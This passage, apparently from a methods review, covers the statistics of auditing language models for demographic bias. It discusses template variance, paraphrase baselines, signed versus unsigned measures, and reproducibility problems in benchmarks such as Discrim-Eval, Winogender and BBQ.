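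Rewordings cannot replace new templates, because all versions of a template share its topic. In the seven-template example, the standard error of the average gap was 0.0074. Suppose half of the variance between templates comes from phrasing and half from topic. Writing four versions of each template would then reduce the standard error to about 0.0058. Writing 28 separate templates would reduce it to 0.0037 with the same number of sentences and model calls.

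## Comparing the group gap with the effect of harmless edits

If a tester changes "he" to "she" in a description of a patient and the model's diagnosis changes, gender may be the reason, but the model might also change its answer after almost any edit. To tell which is true, the tester has to know how much harmless edits of a similar size change the output.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) describe the problem in terms of causal inference. A tester can express the same gender through a pronoun, a noun or a first name, and each edit changes the gender and the wording together. The tester therefore can't give a single answer for the effect of gender on the output without separating it from the effect of the wording.

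### A paraphrase as the control

Yang and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. Make the targeted edit, such as swapping every gender word in a prompt, and calculate the share of *tokens* (the pieces of words that a model processes) that it changes.
2. Have another language model paraphrase the original prompt, changing about the same share of tokens.
3. Run all three versions and measure how far the output for each edited version is from the output for the original.
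4. For each prompt, subtract the paraphrase's distance from the targeted edit's distance, and test whether the average difference is above zero.

The paraphrase has to change as much text as the targeted edit, because larger edits change more answers. In a test on patient descriptions, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home when paraphrasing changed 5% of the tokens, and 14% when it changed 60% of them.

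The simplest distance is whether the answer changed at all. Its average over prompts is the *flip rate*. A finer one is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares the probabilities of all possible answers. If P is the probability of an answer before the edit, Q the probability after it, and M the average of the two, then

divergence = ½ × Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ × Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the most likely answer stays the same, but the divergence is 0.021.

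In a template test, the tester should average the differences from step 4 within each template and run the statistical test on those averages. Each template also needs several paraphrases, because the quirks of a single paraphrase would recur with every filler.

### Medical questions with and without a control

Yang and colleagues tried the method on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those in which gender is clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers from a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. The difference is not significant (p = 0.27). Without the paraphrase comparison, the 14.9% could be mistaken for a serious gender bias.

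That result doesn't rule out a gender effect. The p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points for the difference, so the true excess could be anywhere from about −2 to +3 points. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters changed its answers less often overall, but it changed more of them after the gender swap (7.4%) than after the paraphrase (6.0%, p = 0.04). Subtracting the paraphrase rate reduces the apparent gender effect for that model from 7.4 points to 1.4.

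Yang and colleagues next reanalysed *MedPerturb*, a study that had found language models more sensitive than human experts to patients' gender and writing style. It has 100 patient descriptions and three yes/no questions about each, such as whether the patient needs to visit a clinic. They compared matched paraphrases with four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases like "I think", and adding colourful language. Testing each edit on three questions, two Llama 3.1 models and five measures made 120 tests.

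Only five results were significant after a Bonferroni correction, all for colourful language and the smaller model. None of the 60 tests of the gender edits was significant. But with 100 descriptions, the tests could easily have missed a small effect.

To check that the method can detect an effect, Yang and colleagues also asked "Is this patient male?". Swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers, while the paraphrase changed about 3%. The method can therefore detect a large effect, but this result is little evidence that it can detect subtle ones.

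A paraphrase is a stricter control than running the same prompt again. In *MedPerturb*, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model changed the answers more than repeated runs did. Only two of those 14 also changed the answers more than the paraphrase did on any measure. The two comparisons use different statistics, which may explain part of the drop from 14 to two.

The third reanalysis, of Q-Pain's 50 descriptions of patients in pain, is harder to interpret. In the original study, GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, denied treatment more often to some groups, particularly Asian men. Yang and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of eight groups defined by race and gender. Five differences were significant after correction, and for four of them, paraphrasing one group's description also had a significant effect.

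They conclude that the apparent racial bias may largely reflect a general sensitivity to prompts. But two effects can both be significant without being equally large or having the same cause. Their significance also doesn't explain why the model denied treatment more often to Asian men than to Black men when the rest of the description was the same. The paraphrase results do show that small edits can easily shift this model's average output.

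### Counting changes or measuring their direction

Flip rates and divergences are *unsigned* measures of how much the output changes, so they don't show which group benefits. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in a group gap because it is *signed*. Random sensitivity therefore inflates unsigned measures but mostly just makes a signed gap less precise.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, work out the effect of randomness for yes/no decisions. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability p to one version of a prompt and with probability q to the other. If the tester runs each version once, the probability that the answers differ is

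p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first two terms on the right come from randomness in the model's answers, and the last comes from the gap between groups. Because the gap is squared, a gap of 10 percentage points adds only 1 percentage point to the flip rate.

For example, a model that accepts each applicant, male or female, with a probability of 50% will give different answers in half of the pairs. If it accepts the women with a probability of 60% instead, the flip rate is still 50%, but the signed gap goes from zero to 10 points.

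To measure random variation, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran identical prompts ten times for 16 invented patients. Their main model's decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. A 10% flip rate after a gender swap could therefore far exceed one model's random variation but fall below another's.

They also simulated audits with one run per version. The table gives the results for 300 cases. They used McNemar's test to check whether the differences between versions went more often in one direction than the other.

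| Simulated effect on the probability of "yes" | Flip rate | Expected from randomness alone | Audits with a significant direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 7.8% | 3% |
| 10 points higher in every case | 12.2% | 11.5% | 94% |
| 10 points higher in half, 10 points lower in half | 11.7% | 11.1% | 5% |

The signed test nearly always detects an effect with a consistent direction, even though the flip rate is then only 0.7 points above its expected value, but it rarely detects effects that cancel out.

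The third column uses the randomness in both versions of the prompts. A tester who measures randomness only on the original prompts would compare 12.2% with 7.8% and greatly overestimate the excess. The same method could underestimate the excess if the group swap makes the model's answers more consistent.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) found large differences between the two kinds of measure. Five language models rated the urgency of emergency patients from 9,346 pairs of descriptions that differed in gender and first name. Nemotron-3-Super's rating changed in 43.8% of the pairs, the most of any model, but the changes were close to balanced, with the woman rated less urgent in 0.92 cases for every case in which the man was. Gemini-3-Flash's rating changed in only 11.7% of the pairs, but the ratio was 1.34. Ranking the models by flip rate, the share of pairs in which the rating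 changed, would have placed Nemotron-3-Super below Gemini-3-Flash even though its changes were less one-sided.

### A small bias with a clear direction

Yang and colleagues did find a clear gender bias in a test that measured the direction of the effect. They gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession, then repeated the test with the gender words swapped. Changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 (p far below 10⁻²⁰).

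This bias barely affected the flip rate, which was only 0.6 to 0.7 points higher for the gender swap than for the paraphrase. The log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20 across biographies, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the chosen profession. In a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, one model's excess flip rate was no longer significant, but the directional result was as clear as before.

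The biographies are also separate texts rather than variants of a few templates. The sample contains equal numbers of men and women in each profession, so if editing a biography tends to make "professor" less likely regardless of what is changed, that effect cancels out between the two directions of the swap.

Yang and colleagues applied the same method to Discrim-Eval, the test of 70 decisions about visas, loans and other matters. They compared 14 demographic changes with matched paraphrases on two Llama 3.1 models. None of the changes had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase on any measure, even though changing the applicant from white to Black raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by an average of 1.00 with the larger model.

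All of those measures were unsigned, so they leave open whether the gaps are real. Suppose a change of race raises the log-odds by 1 in all 70 decisions, while paraphrasing raises them by 1 in half of the decisions and lowers them by 1 in the rest. Every change has the same size, so comparing sizes would show no difference. But the race gap is 1, while the average effect of paraphrasing is zero, with a standard error of about 0.12. Tamkin and colleagues had tested the signed gap in Claude 2.0, and Yang and colleagues say their reanalysis of other models does not contradict that result.

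Any claim based on a flip rate, a divergence or another unsigned measure needs a paraphrase baseline. Sometimes no signed measure is available, as when a question has four possible diagnoses and a change from one wrong diagnosis to another has no obvious direction. For a signed gap, the variation between templates already includes random changes in the model's output caused by wording, so a standard error based on enough templates accounts for them. A paraphrase baseline is still useful for judging whether the gap is large compared with the effects of ordinary wording.

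Subtracting a baseline from a signed gap can introduce an error. In a further analysis of Q-Pain, Yang and colleagues estimated the effect of changing a white patient to a Black or Asian one, in that direction only. For GPT-2 Large, the two controls were a paraphrase and an added sentence saying someone had reviewed the patient's record.

| Change of race | Estimated effect on the log-odds of treatment, compared with a paraphrase | Compared with an added sentence |
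|---|---|---|
| White to Black | +0.117 | +0.034 |
| White to Asian | −0.004 | −0.087 (significant) |

The estimates in the two columns differ by 0.083 in both rows. The most likely explanation is that the controls had different average effects on the model, and subtracting them carried that difference into the race estimates. Comparing the Black and Asian versions directly avoids this and gives a difference of 0.121 in both columns. A tester who wants to know the gap between two groups should compare those two groups with each other and report the baseline alongside.

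### A noise floor from translation

A second way to produce harmless edits is to translate sentences into another language and back. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) used this method to study how much the average score on an English bias test changes when its sentences are merely reworded. This matters because audits often translate such a test and interpret a lower average score in the other language as less bias.

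The test had 362 English items, each with a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation. A score of 0.5 means that a model assigns the two equal probability, and a higher score means that it assigns more to the stereotyped one. Ten open models averaged 0.536 in English. Kumar translated the items into seven languages, and separately reworded them by translating them through German, Finnish and Japanese and back into English. A language model also rewrote 100 of the items. The *noise floor* is the average absolute difference between a model's scores on the original and reworded items.

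The typical floor was 0.008. Scores in other languages were lower than in English for all 70 combinations of model and language, by an average of 0.007 in Spanish and 0.030 in Hindi. The Spanish drop is about as large as the floor, and the Hindi drop is nearly four times the floor.

The floor is only a reference point, so Kumar also tested for significance. All ten models received the same translations, so their results are not independent. Kumar therefore averaged each item's change over the models, subtracted the average change from rewording, and ran a sign-flip test on the items.

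| Language | Drop beyond the effect of rewording | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.006 | −0.009 to 0.021 |
| French | 0.016 | 0.000 to 0.032 |
| Chinese | 0.018 | 0.001 to 0.036 |
| Arabic | 0.018 | 0.003 to 0.034 |
| Korean | 0.025 | 0.008 to 0.041 |
| Swahili | 0.028 | 0.010 to 0.046 |
| Hindi | 0.029 | 0.015 to 0.043 |

The drop is clear for Hindi, Swahili and Korean, and borderline for Arabic, Chinese and French. The Spanish result is inconclusive because its interval includes drops as large as those in several other languages.

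Even a clear drop in the average doesn't show that a model is less biased, because items that lean in opposite directions cancel out. If models had become indifferent, their scores on individual items would have moved closer to 0.5, but in most languages they stayed about as far from it as in English. An item's English score had a correlation of 0.48 with its score after rewording, but only 0.23 with its score after translation.

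The floor itself depends on choices that have little to do with the model. German round trips returned 28% of the text fields unchanged and gave a floor of 0.002, while Japanese ones changed more of the text and gave 0.010. The number of items matters as well. If the changes have a standard deviation of σ and average out to zero, the expected floor for n items is

σ × √(2/(πn))

With σ = 0.2 and 360 items, this is 0.008, the same as the typical floor. On the 92 usable items that the language model had rewritten, the floor for German was 0.030, fifteen times its value on the full set. Kumar attributes the difference to the chance selection of items. A floor measured on a few templates would be at least as unreliable, so a tester can't treat it as a fixed property of the model.

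Anyone who adapts this method to counterfactual pairs also has to check that round-trip translation preserves the group words. Finnish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", and 16 of the round trips through Finnish made the two continuations identical.

### Labels that are unusual in themselves

Harmless paraphrases can't reveal an error that comes from the way a template names a group. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) found a likely example in tests that state a person's race. They filled three sets of templates with adjectives for six racial groups, producing sentences like "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics". Language models then classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

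In the set with the most varied templates, most models misread positive or neutral sentences about White people as negative more often than the average for all groups, and they often did the same for African Americans. The pattern was weaker in the other two sets. In the sentences about occupations, several models made no more of these errors for White people than for other groups, although all of them were less likely to misread a neutral sentence about a White person as positive.

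Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are truly biased against White people. They suggest that the apparent bias comes from *markedness*, the tendency to mention a characteristic only when it departs from what readers will assume. American writers often refer to a "Black president" but rarely to a "White president". A sentence that says "White" is unusual, so a model may handle it badly.

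This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. Text that mentions White people by race may also be more likely to concern racial conflict, which could give the word "White" negative associations regardless of how rare it is. The models learned the pattern before any training on sentiment, since four of them showed similar results when prompted to classify the sentences without that training. The pattern may be weaker in newer models. Averaged over the three sets, the largest difference between any two groups in the rate of false "negative" labels was 21 percentage points for Llama-2-13B but 2 points for Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024.

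More templates of the same form can't remove such an error. Earlier, the difference in a pair was the true gap G, plus a deviation u for its template, plus a remainder e. If naming a race shifts the result by the same amount A in every template, the difference becomes

difference = G + A + u + e

Averaging over more templates shrinks the contributions of u and e, but the average approaches G + A rather than G. Suppose the true gap is zero, the label "White" lowers sentiment scores by 0.01, and template-level gaps have a standard deviation of 0.02. With seven templates, the standard error is about 0.0076 and the expected t-value is −1.3, so the result will usually not be significant. With 100 templates, the standard error falls to 0.002 and the expected t-value is −5, so the result will almost certainly be significant even though the true gap is zero.

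The confidence intervals in Kohankhaki and colleagues' study come from five training or prompting runs per model. They measure how much the result varies between runs when the sentences stay the same, so they don't account for the effect of harmless edits either.

Detecting A requires different sentences. The tester can add a version that mentions no race, and compare "a White cartoonist" and "a Black cartoonist" with "a cartoonist". Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend replacing the race with an irrelevant detail, such as eye colour, and, in another version, with an invented nationality, which is rare but has no social meaning. Vohra and Ravikiran used a hobby as the irrelevant detail. If an invented nationality lowers the score as much as "White" does, the label's rarity is a likely explanation.

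A tester can also avoid labels by using first names, or by taking the writer's or patient's group from records or self-identification, as in studies that Kohankhaki and colleagues cite. Names can be rare or associated with social class, but these problems are unlikely to be exactly the same as those with labels. A gap that appears with both labels and names is therefore harder to dismiss as an artefact of either. If the gap appears only with labels, the claim should cover only text that states a person's race.

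## Repeating a published result with other materials, models and runs

Researchers call a result reproducible in three senses. They may mean that reanalyzing the published data gives the same number, that rerunning the same test leads to the same conclusion, or that the claim also holds for materials the original study didn't use.

The difference matters most when there are few templates. In the seven-template example, the average gap is 0.010. Suppose randomness in the model's output adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each pair difference. Over 1,540 pairs this noise nearly averages out, so two runs of the same sentences would usually agree to within 0.004. But two different sets of seven templates could easily disagree by 0.02, twice the gap. A successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that new templates would give the same result.

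| What someone repeats | What stays the same | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation | The model's outputs | Every raw output, labelled with its template, filler and group, and the analysis code |
| The test, on the same model or a newer version | The sentences and instructions | Every filled prompt, the exact model identifier and provider, the date, the decoding settings (temperature, seed, reasoning on or off), and the rules for retries and unusable answers |
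| The claim, on new materials | The groups and the kind of decision | The size of the published gap, the family of sentences it covers, and the rules for choosing templates and names |

### Recomputing and rerunning

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested how 14 language models distribute charitable aid. Lukk released every raw response and the analysis code, so anyone can recompute the results exactly. Rerunning the test is harder because providers update the model behind a given name. Lukk used dated versions where they existed, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", but some models had none. Three of the 14 have downloadable weights, so other researchers can keep querying the same versions indefinitely.

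A model may give different outputs to the same prompt even when its version and settings are fixed. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) set GPT-4.1's temperature to zero and fixed its random seed. Its answer probabilities still varied substantially between identical calls, so they averaged 50 calls per prompt. According to *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), most earlier fairness studies never repeated the same prompt under standard settings.

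One run may be enough for a claim about an average over many sentences, but not for a claim about a single template. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of language models that judge other models' answers, an unchanged rerun moved the total score by only about a point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes. In *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which uses a Filipino version of the BBQ benchmark, many runs scored between 0 and 0.60 on one prompt about stereotypes of gay people, but two runs of one model scored −1.00. The researchers therefore report averages over several runs.

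The amount of randomness also depends on the decision. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) points out that in Bellibatlu and colleagues' clinical test, identical prompts led to different decisions in 2.2% of pairs for intensive care but 17.9% for caution about controlled substances. An audit of opioid prescriptions therefore can't use the overall rate of 8.7% to estimate its own randomness.

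Repeated runs of the same prompts are not a substitute for testing reworded prompts. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) ran 22 versions of BBQ's prompts five times each and found that the prompt version explained more of the variation in bias scores than the repeated runs did.

### New model versions and new training runs

A gap measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran the same hiring test on 14 models, with more than 24,000 paired job postings each. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. In later models, the race gap reversed, and they either favoured women or showed no gender gap. The paper describes this as a change between model generations, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only 2023 model in the test, so its results may not be typical of that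 generation.

Retraining the same model from scratch could also change the gap, because training starts from random values and presents the text in random order. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, measured this effect by training BERT, an early Google language model, 25 times. They distinguish the *artifact*, one particular trained model, from the *procedure* that produced it. Someone checking a released model for bias needs only the artifact, but a claim that a training method reduces bias is about the procedure and needs evidence from several training runs.

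Each of the 25 runs was tested on Winogender, which has sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation between how strongly a system associates each occupation with one gender and that gender's actual share of the workers in it. The score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the runs.

Some of that range may come from the small number of occupations. A correlation of 0.42, the average here, calculated from 60 occupations has a standard error of about 0.11. If the errors were independent, correlations from 25 runs with the same underlying bias would still span about 0.4.

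Their *Multi-Bootstrap* accounts for both sources of uncertainty:

1. Draw 25 training runs at random, with replacement, from the 25 available.
2. Separately draw 60 occupations with replacement.
3. Recalculate the average bias score for the drawn runs and occupations.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

A tester comparing two methods on the same 25 runs uses the same draws for both. Sellam and colleagues trained each model further on text with the gender pronouns swapped at random. This lowered the average bias score from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001), even though the ranges of scores before and after overlapped.

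They then trained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text, which lowered the score further, from 0.256 to 0.192. Whether this second improvement is significant depends on what they resampled.

| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Training runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Resampling only the training runs would have produced a confident claim that might hold only for these 60 occupations.

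van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the exercise with newer but still small models, training ten at each of five sizes. Accuracy on general tasks was mostly consistent between runs of the same size, but scores on gender-bias tests varied widely. They suspect that the bias tests are unreliable, because of too few or poorly written items, rather than that the models differ so much in bias. They did not test this explanation, but the calculation for Winogender suggests that a small test can produce much of such a spread.

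### Two gender-bias tests with altered prompts

*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* repeated two published tests of gender bias and then changed their prompts. In one test, by Dong and colleagues, a model continues a description of a person, and the test measures how gendered the continuation is. The other, P-AT by Onorati and colleagues, uses questions such as whether an expert on some subject is more likely to be male or female.

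Both replications were partial. For Dong and colleagues' test, the researchers used one of several data sets and only the larger models. For P-AT, they could repeat only the results for Flan-T5, a family of Google models, because the published code loaded several other models from files on the original researchers' computers. They describe the overall patterns as consistent with the original results but mention notable discrepancies for specific models, without saying how large the discrepancies were.

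They then made the purpose of each test more obvious. In Dong and colleagues' test, they added "while inferring the described person's gender" to the instruction, and all three bias measures fell in every model. In P-AT, they put the words "Gender Bias Test:" in front of each prompt. The table gives the bias scores for two of P-AT's tasks. A score of zero means no preference.

| Model | Task 7, original prompt | Task 7, altered | Task 8, original prompt | Task 8, altered |
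|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-base | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.42 | −0.10 | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

All eight scores moved towards zero or slightly past it. The table has no standard errors, and the four models are closely related, but the changes are large and consistent. The original scores therefore don't describe how these models answer when the prompt names the purpose of the test. This doesn't show that the original results were wrong, because announcing a bias test changes the meaning of the prompt.

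The paper also reports two different combined sensitivity scores for the model Vicuna-13B, 0.396 in the text and 0.596 in the table, which shows why recomputation is useful. The table is probably right, because the text describes the change as nearly 60%. Readers should be able to check this with the code and data the researchers released.

### Errors in Discrim-Eval's filled prompts

Before reusing someone else's materials, a tester should check whether the versions for different groups differ only in the group words. Christian and Mazor did this for Discrim-Eval, Tamkin and colleagues' test of 70 decisions. They examined the 9,450 filled prompts in the "explicit" part of the data set Anthropic released as "discrim-eval", but not the "implicit" part, which uses names.

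The language model that filled in the templates also smoothed the grammar, so the wording changed along with the demographic details. One template is about a person who wants to join the military. The table lists the words that describe the 60-year-old recruits.

| | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | elderly | young | older | young | older |
| Men | old | elderly | not traditionally young | old | older |
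| Non-binary people | young | not young | older | older | older |

A model that prefers the Black woman to the white woman here may be responding to "young" and "elderly" rather than to race.

To see how common such differences are, Christian and Mazor sorted the prompts into 1,890 sets of five that should differ only in race. After removing the race words and correcting for "a" and "an", they found that 1,729 sets (91%) still contained differences. This check is strict, since a set fails if even one of its five versions has a stray comma.

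Some errors were also more common for particular groups. By their count, which relied partly on a language model, the person's pronouns changed partway through in 24.7% of the prompts about women and 22.3% of those about men, but in only 0.3% of those about non-binary people. The unfinished article "a(n)" remained in 33% of prompts about women, 27% about men and 47% about non-binary people. Such uneven errors can shift the measured gap, and adding prompts with the same fault won't remove the shift.

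The original quality check was very unlikely to have caught this, because people rated the prompts individually. A prompt that calls a 60-year-old "young" can look fine unless it is compared with the version that says "elderly". Tamkin and colleagues collected 405 human ratings, and 98% of them were 4 or 5 out of 5.

Christian and Mazor also removed five of the 70 scenarios. In two of them, "yes" was the worse outcome for the person, as when the question was whether to suspend an account. Reversing the gap in two of 70 scenarios would by itself shrink the average by only about 6%, if the gap were otherwise the same in every scenario.

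They did not rerun Claude 2.0 on corrected prompts, so nobody knows how much of its published gaps came from the faulty wording. They wrote a stricter version of the prompts, in which a program inserts race, gender and matching pronouns into 65 fixed templates. On the resulting 520 prompts, GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model both favoured Black people, as Claude 2.0 had. The direction of that gap therefore doesn't depend on the faulty wording, at least in these two models.

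Filling templates with a program also makes them easier to check. Christian and Mazor estimate that one person can read 70 templates in under two hours, but few teams could read 9,450 finished prompts.

### From charitable appeals to jobs, loans and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether a claim from Lukk's study of charitable aid holds on new materials. Lukk's study used 600 appeals built from 75 handwritten templates. When models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, appeals with Black, Hispanic and Asian names scored 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05 points higher than those with White names. When models ranked several appeals together, those with Asian names came 0.067 positions lower than those with White names. Those with Hispanic names came 0.044 positions lower, with an interval that just includes zero, and those with Black names showed no difference.

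Lukk concludes that the format of the test can change the direction of the bias. The evidence for a reversal is strongest for Asian names, but even their rating advantage is barely significant, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.09. The intervals may also be too narrow. Lukk's regression has a random intercept for the language model but no random effects for names or random slopes for scenarios, so it doesn't account for gaps that vary between the 15 scenarios.

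Vohra and Ravikiran moved the test to hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 applications in each domain from AgentFairBench and paired each with the 40 names Lukk had used. Five current models rated the applications, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them in groups of four. The study used 40,726 requests: 29,970 for the main test, 2,500 for a rerun of Lukk's appeals and 8,256 for later extensions. Even with that many requests, each domain has only 12 applications.

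The 36 planned comparisons were of Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White names, and of women against men, for each domain and format. None was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The main results for Black names compared with White names were as follows.

| Test | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring (points) | +0.047 | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Rating, lending (points) | +0.045 | 0.016 to 0.074 |
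| Rating, triage (points) | +0.003 | −0.015 to 0.021 |
| Ranking, hiring, with extra data (positions) | +0.008 | −0.044 to 0.060 |

The rating advantage clearly didn't carry over to triage. The result is ambiguous for hiring and lending. The hiring estimate is about half of Lukk's 0.09, but the two differ by 0.043 with a standard error of about 0.033, so they are compatible. The hiring and lending intervals also exclude zero before correction. The equivalence test only just puts the hiring advantage below 0.09, and a true advantage of 0.06 would fit both studies.

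### Which nulls the study could not establish

For rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin at 0.067 positions, the size of Lukk's penalty for Asian names. Their first hiring results were too imprecise to exclude a gap that large, so they collected 12,000 more ranked places. They disclose that they decided to collect more data after seeing the first estimate. With all the data, they concluded that any gap between Black and White names in hiring is smaller than 0.052 positions.

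They could not do the same for lending and triage, where the smallest ranking gaps the test could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, both well above the margin.

The evidence for hiring is also limited because Lukk found the ranking penalty for Asian names, while the bound of 0.052 is for Black names, for which Lukk found no penalty. Vohra and Ravikiran's primary test also compares Black and White names; it is whether the gap between them changes direction between rating and ranking. For Asian names in hiring, the interval for the difference between the two formats runs from −0.29 to 0.24 standard deviations. A reversal of the published size would be roughly 0.1, so the data can't exclude it.

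To check that their analysis could detect a real gap, they planted artificial ones in the triage rankings.

| Planted gap (standard deviations) | Recovered gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detects gaps of 0.25 or more. But Lukk's penalty of 0.067 positions is about 0.06 standard deviations on this scale, and the analysis could not distinguish planted gaps of that size from zero. Planting gaps tests only the statistics, not whether the models associate the names with the intended groups.

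A replication on new materials can fail because of the materials or the models. To separate the two, Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's original appeals to their five models. Asian names ranked 0.064 positions lower (interval −0.173 to 0.044), and Black names scored 0.193 points higher (−0.133 to 0.544). Both differences are in the same direction as Lukk's, but two random results would both match a quarter of the time. The rating interval is also more than seven times as wide as Lukk's. The rerun therefore can't show whether the effect depends on the charity appeals.

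The ranking instructions may also differ in an important way. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and models tied every group of applications that differed only in hobbies or in the race suggested by the names. Those groups gave no information about bias, so all the ranking results come from groups in which the applications differed in quality. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that part of Lukk's reversal may come from forcing models to choose an order.

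They conclude that audit results reflect the audit's design more than demographic bias. Their main evidence is that being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. But the interval for the difference between these two effects includes zero, so the conclusion is stronger than this comparison supports.

### A reversal that came from the applications

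The race gap at first seemed to reverse in the part of the hiring test that used reworded instructions and put Black and White names on different applications. With one rewording, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 points and those with White names averaged 3.43.

The mismatch came from the schedule that assigned names to applications. The length of its cycle shared a common factor with the number of applications, so each application received names from only some of the groups. For example, if a tester assigns names from eight groups in rotation to 12 applications, the first application gets names only from groups 1 and 5, however many rounds there are.

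As a result, the applications given Black names were weaker. With the original instructions, they averaged 2.96 points, while those given White names averaged 3.39. The gap was about −0.43 before the rewording and −0.42 after it. When Vohra and Ravikiran repeated the test with every group equally represented on each application, rewording changed the race gap by no more than about 0.01 points, with intervals of roughly ±0.06.

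A tester can catch this error before looking at any group gap by counting how often each group appears with each template. This check is especially important when a study runs only part of its design to save money, because a subset of a balanced design may not be balanced.

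## What benchmark authors and their critics say about few templates

Many testers run a published benchmark instead of writing their own templates. The researchers who wrote these benchmarks often warned against conclusions that later users drew anyway.

Winogender (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, 2018) tests whether software links a pronoun to the right person. The sentence encoder association test, or SEAT (May, Wang and colleagues, *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, 2019), tests whether a model represents sentences about one group as closer to pleasant words, for example. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) has a model answer multiple-choice questions about short texts. HolisticBias (Smith, Hall and colleagues, *I'm sorry to hear that*, 2022) covers nearly 600 ways of describing people.

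| Test | Templates | Generated items | Items per template | Significance test in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender | 120 | 720 | 6 | None for the gender gap |
| SEAT | 36 | 4,506 | 125 | Permutation test with Holm's correction |
| BBQ | 325 | 58,492 | 180 | None in the main text |
| HolisticBias | 26 | 459,758 | 17,683 | Mann–Whitney test for each pair of descriptions |

HolisticBias has by far the most sentences and the fewest templates.

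BBQ and Winogender were still in use in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on BBQ, and *The Confidence Trap* (2026) compares language models on Winogender. Researchers still used SEAT to evaluate a debiasing method in 2024, and a 2025 survey of fairness datasets includes HolisticBias.

### Evidence of bias, but not of its absence

Winogender has two templates for each of 60 occupations. In one, the pronoun refers to the person with the occupation, such as a paramedic, and in the other to someone else, such as a passenger. Each template can use any of three pronouns and either of two ways to name the other person ("the passenger" or "someone").

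Rudinger and colleagues tested three systems, which gave different answers for "he" and "she" in 68%, 28% and 13% of the 240 sentence pairs. They didn't test whether the average gap could be due to chance, but their percentages allow a rough check. The third system linked male pronouns to the occupation 87% of the time and female pronouns 80%, a net difference of about 17 pairs out of at most 31 that differed. McNemar's test gives a χ² of at least 9 for this gap, above the significance threshold of 3.84. If the two pairs from each template always gave the same result, the χ² would fall to 4.5, which is still significant. For the second system, the same calculation gives 5.5, or 2.7 if the two pairs always gave the same result, so its average gap is less certain.

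The Winogender paper describes its test as having "high positive predictive value and low negative predictive value". This means the test may show that a system is biased but can't show that a system is unbiased, because the system may still treat the pronouns differently in sentences or occupations the test doesn't include.

May and colleagues and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues state the same limit for their tests. May and colleagues also warn that positive results may not generalise beyond the words and sentences they tested.

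### How model developers used Winogender

Developers of large language models soon began to report Winogender results for their models. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's Gopher, treats similar accuracy across pronouns as a sign of less gender bias. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) similarly says an unbiased model would interpret the pronoun correctly whatever its gender.

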